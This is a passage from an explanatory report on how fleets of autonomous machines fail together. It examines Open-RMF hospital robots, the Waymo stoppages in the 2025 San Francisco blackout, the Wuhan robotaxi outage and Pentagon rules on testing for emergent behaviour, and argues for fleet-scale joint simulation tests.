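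The fire does show why testers should not assume in a simulation that the safety rules always work. When Amazon's robot-centric model predicts traffic, for example, a simulated robot has to reserve each place before entering it, and waits if another robot has the reservation. This is reasonable for studying congestion, but it means the robots can never collide. To look for collisions, testers would have to let robots report the wrong position, miss a message or fail to stop.

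### Booking space in a hospital

When Changi General Hospital in Singapore began using robots in 2015, it had to build dedicated lifts for them. Wong (2022) reports in *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other* that this became impractical as the hospital added more brands of robot. Work that began in 2018 to solve such problems led to Open-RMF, free software that lets robots from different makers share a building. Singapore's hospitals use a version called RoMi-H.

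Open-RMF leaves each robot maker's control software in place. A program called a fleet adapter translates between that software and a shared traffic schedule, which lists every robot's planned route and timing. Open Robotics' *RMF Core Overview* explains that fleets use the schedule to plan around one another. If two plans still conflict, perhaps because a trolley has delayed one robot, the schedule alerts the fleets involved and they negotiate.

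Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare* (2020) describes how three fleets negotiate. Each fleet first proposes its ideal plan, then a plan that works around one of the other fleets, and finally one that works around both. A separate program, the judge, adds up the delays in each complete set of plans and picks the set with the lowest total. The judge can give urgent tasks more weight.

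Two fleets need four proposals to cover every order of priority, three fleets need 15 and four fleets need 64. These numbers are manageable when a few robots meet at a door, but not when hundreds share a grid. ROSCon's *The State of Open-RMF* (2024) therefore lists hospitals, hotels and airports as suitable for the current version, and rules out dense warehouses.

The makers also decide how much control to give Open-RMF:

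- With full control, it can choose each robot's path.
- With "traffic light" control, it can only pause and restart the robots.
- With "read only" access, it sees where the robots are going but cannot direct them.

Open Robotics allows at most one read-only fleet in any shared space. If robots from two read-only fleets met in a hospital corridor, Open-RMF could predict the deadlock but could not make either robot give way. If a fleet has no connection to Open-RMF, other fleets cannot use Open-RMF to coordinate with it.

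### One conflict over a lift

Changi General Hospital's *Driving automation in and beyond healthcare* describes a robot called Temi-Bot that waits at a lift lobby to let out Missy-Bot, a robot from another maker. If neither gave way, both would be stuck and nobody else could use the lift.

If both fleets gave Open-RMF full control, it would resolve the conflict roughly as follows. The delays are invented.

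1. Both fleet adapters post their plans. Missy-Bot will cross the lobby when it leaves the lift. Temi-Bot will drive to a waiting spot in front of the door.
2. The schedule detects that the two robots will need the same piece of floor at the same time, and alerts both fleets.
3. Each fleet works out how to accommodate the other. Temi-Bot could wait at the edge of the lobby, which would cost 15 seconds. Missy-Bot could squeeze out past Temi-Bot, which would cost 40.
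4. The judge chooses the 15-second delay, and Temi-Bot waits.
5. Missy-Bot drives out, and its adapter ends its lift session, the period in which the lift is reserved for it.
6. Temi-Bot's adapter requests the lift. A lift adapter checks that this would not interrupt another robot, then passes the request to a program that operates the lift's controller.
7. The lift reports that it has reached the right floor and opened its doors. Temi-Bot enters, and the lift stays reserved until it gets out.

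Users have reported faults at several of these steps. *RMF does not send a command to board the lift* (MrOCW) describes a robot that never received the instruction to enter. The robot's request named the floor "L03", while the lift reported "L3". That mismatch would explain the fault, because the software would never recognise that the lift had arrived. A person would understand both names, and each system could pass its own tests despite the mismatch.

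The Robot Report describes an Open-RMF release that fixed another fault. When a robot changed its plan while using a lift, the adapter could wrongly keep or release the robot's lift reservation. Keeping it too long makes everyone else wait, and releasing it too early may let another robot call the lift away.

If a robot fails to enter a lift, Open-RMF releases the lift, sends the robot back to its waiting spot and requests the lift again, according to cwrx777 in *Preventing rotation in lift and use docking to enter and exit*. This makes sense if a person was briefly in the way. But if the robot fails for the same reason every time, it gets stuck in a livelock and keeps calling the lift away from people who need it.

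Another fault depended on the number of lifts. cwrx777 had an installation with more than ten, each reporting its position once a second. A robot waiting for one lift repeated its request whenever any lift reported, so it sent more than ten requests a second. A test with one lift would have shown only one. A developer explained that Open-RMF repeats requests because messages were often lost in its early days.

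### What the simulator includes

Developers simulate a hospital with Open-RMF by marking the walls, doors, lifts and robot routes on a floor plan, which a program turns into a three-dimensional building. According to Open Robotics' *Simulation*, the coordination software runs in the simulation exactly as it does on site. Simulated doors and lifts take time to move, and developers can add crowds of people. TRL-RMF's *Basic Test Videos* shows a simulated test in which robots from two manufacturers resolve a conflict over a lift in a model of a Singapore library.

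The simulated robots are much simpler than real ones. The standard model moves in straight lines between points and assumes no fixed obstacles block its path. It stops if it detects something ahead, but it does not run a real robot's navigation software, because doing that for every robot would take too much computing power. The simulation can therefore test how Open-RMF settles a conflict in the lobby, but not how a particular maker's robot would react to a wheelchair parked there.

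Open Robotics encourages robot makers to supply more accurate models but does not require them to. In *Information about simulation environment* (mb0514), a researcher asks for a simulated version of the interface through which robots made by MiR receive commands. A developer replies that none exists for Open-RMF's simulator and recommends building one. The developer believes the adapters listed for other makers are also for physical robots.

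Lifts need care too. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that help human porters when they are busy. Its main model gives every lift journey a fixed delay, so no robot or porter ever has to wait for another to finish with the lift. The researchers then made robots and porters share two lifts:

| Time for one lift cycle | Reduction in late jobs from adding robots |
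|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 2.3 percentage points |
| 2.2 minutes | 7.2 percentage points |
| 4.0 minutes | 11.1 percentage points |

The robots' benefit varied almost fivefold depending on lift speed. In a test with far too little lift capacity, 87 percent of jobs were late without robots. Adding robots reduced this by 12 percentage points, but the share of late jobs was still unacceptable. The simulation leaves out patients and visitors, who would make the lifts busier.

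### Faults found on site

Engineers at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia used Open-RMF to send a robot carrying blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022) reports that the robot succeeded, passing through two doors and a busy corridor. The doors had no computer connection, so the engineers built devices to open them, including one that swiped a key card. The devices ran out of power and created a security risk. The team also had to check for places without a mobile signal and keep the robot away from the lifts, where hospital traffic was heavy.

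The researchers had controlled two different robots together in a test area but had not yet run several in the hospital. Their hospital trial therefore shows that one robot can work with a hospital's doors and people, but not how robots behave when they meet one another there.

*Scaling Open-RMF* (Vibhute and Oh, 2024) describes faults from sites with several robots, including negotiations that could end in deadlock in long, narrow corridors. When Open-RMF finds no solution, it lets the robots continue towards their goals and tries again a few seconds later, as a developer explains in *Scalability of OpenRMF for large multi-robot deployments in dynamic environments (e.g., airports)*. That usually works in an open hall, where robots can drive around one another, but not in a narrow corridor.

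The developers added a setting that lets only one robot at a time into a marked area. It would prevent the standoff between the two delivery robots, but only one robot could then enter their 20-metre corridor every 20 seconds, even if all of them were going the same way.

One site had one charger for every two robots, but Open-RMF could not share chargers between robots. Staff also could not remove one robot for repair without shutting down its whole fleet. Robots lost their wireless connection as they moved. The developers have since added charging schedules and a way to take a single robot out of service, and they recommend restarting a robot's wireless link when too many messages fail.

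A simulation could have revealed the charger shortage and the corridor deadlocks, because the floor plan shows the chargers and corridors. It would have needed to include the actual number of chargers and run enough robots for long enough that they had to recharge. The wireless failures are harder to predict because they depend on the building's walls and equipment.

Vibhute and Oh recommend starting on site with one robot on every route, then adding more and creating the conflicts they expect. They also ask the hospital to set off its fire alarm during a test, and they invite the customer to try the system, because customers are almost always better at finding bugs.

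### Who has the software

Ocado can put its real control software, its robot models and yesterday's orders into one simulation because it owns or operates all of them. If the simulated robots behave differently from the real ones, its engineers can correct the models. A hospital with robots from several makers can run the real Open-RMF software that coordinates them, but it needs the makers' help to run the robots' own software too. Without that help, it tests Open-RMF against simplified robots that always follow instructions.

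Singapore has a national standard, TR 93, for exchanging data between robots, lifts and doors (Changi General Hospital, 2022). Changi General Hospital also certifies the companies that connect robots to RoMi-H. These measures should reduce faults like the mismatched floor names. But a robot that sends every message in the right format can still take twice as long to leave a lift as its model predicts.

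Hospitals could require makers to supply an accurate simulation model of a robot as a condition of purchase, and check it by comparing the simulated robot with the real one at a door, in a lift and in a crowded corridor. Makers could supply the model as a compiled program, as the FAA did with ACAS Xa, so they would not have to reveal their source code. Hospitals would also need a new version whenever the maker updated the robots, so that the model still matched their behaviour.

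## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, writes the driving software for its whole fleet, as Ocado does for its warehouse robots, but its cars drive on streets that others run. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can cross junctions where the lights are out, and they did so more than 7,000 times that day. But by evening, Waymos were stopped at junctions across the affected area because too many were waiting for help from the same small group of people.

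### The outage hour by hour

A Waymo car treats an intersection with a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it first sends a confirmation request to remote assistance, people who answer queries from driverless vehicles about how to proceed. The car waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

The best evidence of what happened that day comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Waymo (2026) submitted its account on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also draws on police, fire and emergency management records.

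| Time | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it | City |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for assistance rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
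| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes | City |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later | City |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of driverless cars causing problems reach their peak | City |

Waymo attributes the surge in requests at 5 pm to the scale of the blackout and to its cars' caution at dark signals. Its filing gives no hourly count of dark signals, so outsiders cannot check how closely the requests followed the spread of the outage. The sun also set at about 5 pm, which may have made the junctions harder to judge.

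Waymo suspended the service nearly an hour after the surge began. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told a city hearing in March that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) thought Waymo should have stopped as soon as its cars had trouble. Finishing a trip is usually best for the passenger, but during the outage it could also take the car through more dark junctions and lead to more requests.

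### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of nearly two per car. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which would be almost twice the number of Waymos that were in the area.

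After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the car in about 63 cases, although some of those cars were already parked out of the way.

The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of how well the cars handled dark signals. As Waymo points out, they include waits in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles. They also exclude stops shorter than two minutes. Even if every counted stop had happened at a dark signal, the fleet would have made more than four crossings for each stop, so a tester who judged each crossing separately would have passed most of the crossings.

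The city's figures measure the effect on everyone else. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several cars, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. A general rise in reports during the blackout cannot explain the sevenfold difference, because calls to 911 rose by only about 40 percent that day.

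Stopped Waymos blocked public transport in seven of the incidents, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city counted at least four times when first responders moved driverless cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city thinks its own records miss many cases because its staff put their work ahead of paperwork. It also admits it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

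Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of call time on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Similar trouble had occurred on 8 June 2025, when five calls produced no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

Waymo said in its filing that the trouble began at about 5 pm, but Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's director of emergency management, said at the March hearing that it began almost immediately. Both could be right, because one car outside a burning substation is a serious problem for a fire crew but hardly affects the average performance of hundreds of cars.

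### A queue that forms only in a large fleet

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they worked during smaller outages. A simple calculation shows how such requests can work for a small fleet but fail for a large one.

Suppose 70 assistants are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can give 140 answers a minute. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the March hearing that Waymo had about 70 assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The 30 seconds and the driving times below are invented. The example also assumes that all 70 assistants are working, that all 829 cars are in the dark area at once, and that no cars elsewhere need help.

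If a car drives for D minutes between questions and gets its answer in half a minute, then

requests per minute = number of cars ÷ (D + 0.5)

With D = 6, the fleet makes 829 ÷ 6.5 = 128 requests a minute. The assistants can answer them all, so each car waits only 30 seconds, and about 64 cars are stopped at any moment.

With D = 2, the fleet would need 829 ÷ 2.5 = 332 answers a minute but can get only 140. Each answer keeps one car moving for two minutes, so 140 × 2 = 280 cars are driving at any moment and the other 549 are stopped. The average wait is 549 ÷ 140, or just under four minutes. Asking three times as often therefore increases the number of stopped cars more than eightfold.

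The size of the fleet matters just as much. These are the results for different fleets when each car drives for two minutes between questions:

| Cars | Driving | Standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 30 s |
| 350 | 280 | 70 | 30 s |
| 500 | 280 | 220 | 94 s |
| 829 | 280 | 549 | 235 s |

Above 350 cars, all 70 assistants are always busy, and each additional car adds one to the number standing still. This is a phase change in Mogul's sense. A developer who simulated 80 cars would find only 16 assistants busy on average, and the system would pass even if the simulation ran for a thousand hours.

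If 829 cars each go from sending a request every six minutes to sending one every two, about 500 of them will be standing still within five minutes. When they go back to one request every six minutes, the queue takes about 12 minutes to clear.

The real overload was much milder than the example's bad case, in which the fleet would reach 1,593 long stops in under 12 minutes. Waymo's cars took 11 hours to reach that number. There were probably far fewer than 829 cars in the area at once, or they sent requests for help less often than the example assumes. Nobody outside the company can redo the calculation with real figures, because Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing the ratio of assistants to cars or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic.

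Each car in the example makes the others wait longer, much as Phillips and colleagues' drones did on their shared radio network, even though the cars never meet or exchange messages.

Cars that block one another make the problem worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were in the way of others. If five wait in a line at a junction, the other four can't move until the first does, so an assistant who doesn't know their order could answer four requests without freeing a car. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. Smith offered this as speculation, and Waymo has since confirmed only that there was a backlog.

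Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described the same pattern. He said that when the first Waymo in a long line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026).

### What a joint test needed to include

Waymo uses simulation extensively. In 2021, it introduced the simulator Simulation City, which generates whole journeys from driving data, and in 2023 its researchers released Waymax, a research simulator that supports log replay and closed-loop simulation. Both are mainly for testing how a car drives among other road users. In its blog post about the outage and its answers to the commission, Waymo does not mention simulating a citywide blackout, either beforehand or in response.

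A simulation of one Waymo at a dark junction would be a sensible start, but the car would probably pass. To reproduce what happened on 20 December, the simulated operational environment needed several more parts:

| Part | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| A dark district | Requests pile up only if many signals fail together and stay dark |
| Human traffic | Congestion stopped cars for other reasons, and police directed some junctions by hand |
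| Remote assistants | Their number and speed limit how many cars can keep moving |
| Phone networks | If mobile masts lose power too, no answer reaches the cars |
| Depots | Waymo's buildings lost power on a day when it had to bring its cars in |
| Emergency hotlines | Dispatchers could not get a blocking car moved while they were on hold |

Most of these can be simple models. Developers could first run the real driving software at a few hundred simulated dark junctions, in daylight and at night, to measure how often it requests help. They could then use that rate in a model of the whole fleet and its assistants, which would not need to simulate cameras or three-dimensional streets. If stopped cars cause congestion and congestion makes other cars request help more often, the rate would change during the test, so the two parts would have to run together.

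The pass conditions should cover the fleet and the people around it. For example, a test might fail if more than 20 cars stand in traffic lanes for over two minutes, if two stopped cars block the same street, or if an emergency call goes unanswered for more than 30 seconds. The first two limits are invented. The third is a state legal requirement, according to Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing.

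The test should also continue after the simulated company suspends its service. The city received the most reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended its own, perhaps partly because people reported cars that had been stuck for some time. But the cars still had to park or return to a depot, and some would have met more dark signals on the way. Waymo says it brought them back in waves. A joint test could compare that plan with parking every car at the nearest safe kerb.

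Phone network failures deserve separate simulation runs. Smith pointed out that if the power cut had disabled all wireless communications, the cars could have received no remote assistance. Hiring more assistants would not help in that case. Developers would need to know how each car behaves when its request for help gets no answer, and where a few hundred such cars would end up.

These problems were foreseeable. Smith recalls that in late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended planning for emergencies. Smith and Matt Wansley had also called for planning that covered lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and roads blocked by driverless cars. Before the state approved Waymo's expansion in San Francisco, the city's transport and fire officials had reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic.

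### Waymo's changes and the city's request

Waymo has made two changes aimed directly at the backlog. It added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests.

In the queue example, the second change could cut the number of cars standing still from 549 to 64 if cars in a marked area made requests every six minutes instead of every two. Avoiding a queue by adding staff alone would take 166 assistants, and 166 cars would still be waiting for an answer at any moment. The alert is useful only if it leads to quick action, because the jam in the example forms in about five minutes.

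Reducing the number of checks could also lead to more mistakes. Waymo introduced them out of caution, and some may have stopped a car from entering a junction unsafely. A test of the new software should therefore count unsafe crossings as well as stationary cars, just as testers of TCAS count the near-collisions it causes.

The improvement also has a limit. If each car asks one question every six minutes, 70 assistants can serve about 910 cars before a queue forms. If the number of cars in San Francisco grew by a tenth from 829, a blackout like the one in the example could cause a jam again, even with the new software. Those 829 cars are only part of Waymo's fleet, which is spread over many cities (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*).

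Waymo has also increased training for its emergency hotline staff and set up a way to deal with the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised and agreed that the city relies too much on first responders to move stopped cars. One idea discussed there was to pay workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled robotaxis.

Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic signals successfully, that it had already identified improvements, and that it has a team on duty day and night to manage incidents. This is a fair defence of each car's driving, but it doesn't address the city's main concern, a larger fleet in a worse emergency.

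The city wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, and to update them as they expand. Companies would have to consult local agencies and, on request, test the plans on the road or in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined emergency. They would also have to share the number, length and location of their cars' stops.

Scaling the exercises to fleet size is the right approach, because a plan that works with 300 cars can fail with 800. But a tabletop exercise is better at showing whether people know whom to call than at finding how many cars it takes for a queue to form. Participants would need results from a fleet simulation to estimate that number. San Francisco cannot build a realistic simulation without the data on stops, but Waymo treats much of that data as confidential and initially withheld even the total number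 of stops, 1,593.

### More than 100 cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis stopped. Some stopped on major ring roads, and videos showed other vehicles hitting them from behind, but police reported no injuries.

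*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated road. The passenger called customer service repeatedly but got no answer, and after about half an hour a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because the traffic was fast. The 20-minute journey took almost two hours.

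The cause is still uncertain. Police suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops probably meant the cars had lost contact with the company's central computers, and that the driving software had not failed. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the event, presents this explanation as fact but cites no official finding. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that, as of early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

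If Zhu is right, developers could have seen the basic failure by cutting one car's connection. In Kopetz and colleagues' terms, the hundred stopped cars would be mostly resultant, meaning a sum of individual stops. The customer service overload would be emergent, because a single stranded passenger would have got through. A joint test would have helped with the overload and shown which roads the stopped cars would block.

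The stop may have been deliberate. A driverless car that cannot continue is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable state in which a crash is unlikely. FintecDaily quotes an industry source who believes the Wuhan cars were following such a strategy. Smith has argued for four years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, and doubts that a car qualifies as highly automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. This objection is stronger for larger fleets, because other drivers can usually get around the hazard of one stopped car, but a hundred stopped cars can block the routes that recovery crews need.

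### The fireworks jam of July 2026

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. More than 30 of them blocked a parking area for hours. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) adds that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them. Some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours.

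Waymo told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and drained some of its cars' batteries. Radio Big Boy's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), which summarises NBC News reporting, also mentions unplanned road closures. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, attributed more of the jam to the cars. He said they were struggling with the crowds before the fireworks began, and later stopped in traffic lanes and brought the streets to a standstill, trapping shuttle buses.

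These accounts are compatible, because heavy traffic can stop robotaxis and stopped robotaxis make traffic heavier. Without the cars' records, nobody can say how much of the jam would have formed if no Waymos had been on the road. A closed-loop simulation could estimate this by running the same crowd and road closures with no Waymos, then with 20, 50 and 100.

The flat batteries made recovery harder, because a car with no charge needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic, while a car waiting for an answer can drive off once it gets one. A simulation would show this only if it tracked each car's battery and ran for several hours. Waymo's new way of marking blackouts would have done little to help, because it was designed for dark signals and the trouble on 4 July came from crowds and congestion.

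Waymo replied to the criticism by pointing out that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches. That is relevant, but those events may have had more exits, fewer closures or fewer robotaxis in one place.

### What regulators have done since

San Francisco cannot set rules for robotaxis, because California regulates them through the Public Utilities Commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In mid-July, Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary, asking for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as normal ones. Under the proposal, companies would have to prove that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them at major events. Because it is impractical to gather 100,000 people for a rehearsal, a joint test in simulation could provide some of that proof.

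Another state law, AB 1777, provides for "geofences" at emergency scenes, which are electronic boundaries that driverless cars are instructed to stay outside. Geofence messages work only if the cars can act on them. During the December outage, the city messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 pm asking them to avoid a fire, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire crews. A joint test should therefore send a geofence message to cars that are already stuck or waiting for an answer.

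In its toughest recent action, the California DMV banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars had driven into construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. The ban shows that the state will act quickly on dangerous driving by individual cars, but it does not address the problem of a fleet that stops.

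Texas has gone further on emergencies. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new regulations that require licences and emergency response plans and strengthen oversight of fleets. The regulations followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders.

In response to the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new robotaxi licences, which also prevented companies from adding cars to existing fleets. On 14 April, three ministries ordered nationwide self-inspections, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). The review ended in late June and some cities began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August, Apollo Go was taking passengers again in parts of Wuhan, mostly on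 simpler roads away from the centre.

On 4 August, China also released a mandatory safety standard, effective 1 July 2027, for cars that drive themselves, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run simulation, field and road tests during development. The draft that officials completed in June required a car to cope using its own systems if communications become unstable or remote assistance fails.

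That requirement addresses a weakness behind the San Francisco stoppages and, if Zhu is right, the Wuhan stoppage too. A car that can reach the roadside without help doesn't have to wait in a traffic lane for an answer. A manufacturer could demonstrate this ability with a single simulated car, but a hundred cars looking for the same stretch of kerb might still block the road, so the simulations should include a whole fleet.

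## Drone boats and the Pentagon's rule on emergent behaviour

The US military's main rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testers to look for emergent behaviour, whereas rules for robotaxis mostly concern how a single car behaves. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen.

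### What the directive requires

All these weapons must go through realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive's glossary does not define emergent behaviour, and the testing section does not specify how many machines should run together.

| Wording in the directive | What testers have to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Realistic operational environments" | Show that the weapon works as anticipated in conditions like those of use | Which other friendly machines those conditions include |
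| "Adaptive adversaries" | Show that it still works when an enemy takes realistic countermeasures | How skilled the enemy in the test must be, and how long it has to adapt |
| "Unanticipated emergent behavior" | Analyse it | What counts, how to look for it and how much is too much |

General pass conditions can detect behaviour that nobody has anticipated. A progress condition, for example, detects livelock even if nobody predicted it.

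The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, lost communications, coding errors and unanticipated situations. But its duty to minimise failures only requires reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. In an unintended engagement, a weapon uses force against something its operators did not mean to attack. Two drone boats that collide have failed under the broad definition, but neither has attacked anything, so it is unclear how far the duty covers them.

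The directive does not cover unarmed machines. If an unarmed scout boat works alongside an armed one, the directive applies only to the armed boat, although either can get in the other's way. A careful tester would treat the scout as part of the armed boat's operational environment, but the directive does not explicitly require this.

Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review, including those that protect a base from missile attack under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The testing requirement still applies in both cases.

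Paul Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noticed that the 2023 version of the rule softened one passage. Testing and training previously had to "ensure" that weapons would work as described, but now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The softer wording is more accurate, because no practical number of tests can rule out a rare interaction. However, it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

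After a software change, testers have to identify any new operating states and test how the weapon behaves in them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the requirement also covers changes that come from machine learning. The weapon's owners must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more tests. The arrival of another maker's boat would reasonably count as such a change.

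### A narrower definition in the test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. It covers unarmed systems too. Testers must characterise emergent behaviour as a system learns, and document any they see.

The manual defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that arises from "interactions of simple components within a complex AI system". Kopetz and colleagues' definition does not require the behaviour to be unexpected. The manual's definition covers two programs in one boat that give conflicting steering commands. Unless testers count two boats as one system, it does not cover boats that each follow their own rules correctly but block each other. A test team could therefore follow the manual closely without ever running boats from two makers together.

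The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI. The department plans to add them when test procedures mature. The omission of reinforcement learning is a large gap for joint testing, because it is a common way to train machines to work as a group.

The manual tells test organisations to seek contract terms that give them software emulations and descriptions of each system's interfaces, which would help a great deal. A hospital needs something similar from its robot makers, but the Pentagon is a much more powerful customer.

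A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still easily change the design. According to the department, the guidebook addresses the difficulties of removing human operators and recommends evaluating systems repeatedly as their abilities grow.

### Pressure to change the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. CSIS also discusses treating a "kill chain", the sequence of machines and software that finds and attacks a target, as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, interactions between the machines in the chain would clearly fall within the testing rule.

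In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision to its autonomous weapons policy that shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he warned weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Joint tests would be easy to cut because they need equipment from several makers and usually come after each machine has passed its own tests.

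Congress may put some of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would codify the review process and specify criteria for testing. It would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and the office would then struggle to add large joint trials to its existing work.

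The same bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be especially useful for faults that arise between different makers' systems, because no single maker sees both sides.

### Mixing real boats with simulated ones

The manual recommends live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real equipment with two kinds of simulation. In a hypothetical example, the Navy wants to know how 60 drone boats from three makers will behave together but has only four boats available.

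| Part of the test | Who or what takes part | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Real people and real equipment | Four drone boats at sea, with their support crews |
| Virtual | Real people operating simulated equipment | Six operators at consoles, supervising simulated boats |
| Constructive | Simulated people and simulated equipment | The other simulated boats and the enemy |

Each real boat reports its position to a shared simulation several times a second. The simulation moves the other 56 boats in response, then sends their positions to the real boats' control software as if radar or radio had detected them. A real boat may swerve to avoid a simulated one, and if it fails to swerve, there is no physical collision. The mixed test of cooperative cruise control had the same advantage.

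The method suits systems that are too numerous to gather in one place or too dangerous to run together. The manual asks testers to use it to explore failures and degraded conditions safely and to repeat particular scenarios. For example, testers could stall a simulated boat in front of a real one a hundred times, at different distances and speeds, without damaging the real boat.

The operators are as important as the boats. If a boat stalls, they might first stop the others or first try to restart it. A fully simulated test would need a model of how people make that choice, whereas a virtual test puts trained people at the consoles and records what they do.

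Mixed tests have two main weaknesses. Like hardware-in-the-loop tests, they have to run in real time, and the Navy has too few boats and operators to run many at once. They also leave the radar and cameras untested if the simulation sends a simulated boat's position straight to the control software. A real boat may avoid a simulated hull every time but fail to detect a real hull that is low, grey and stationary in choppy water.

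### Two accidents in Navy trials

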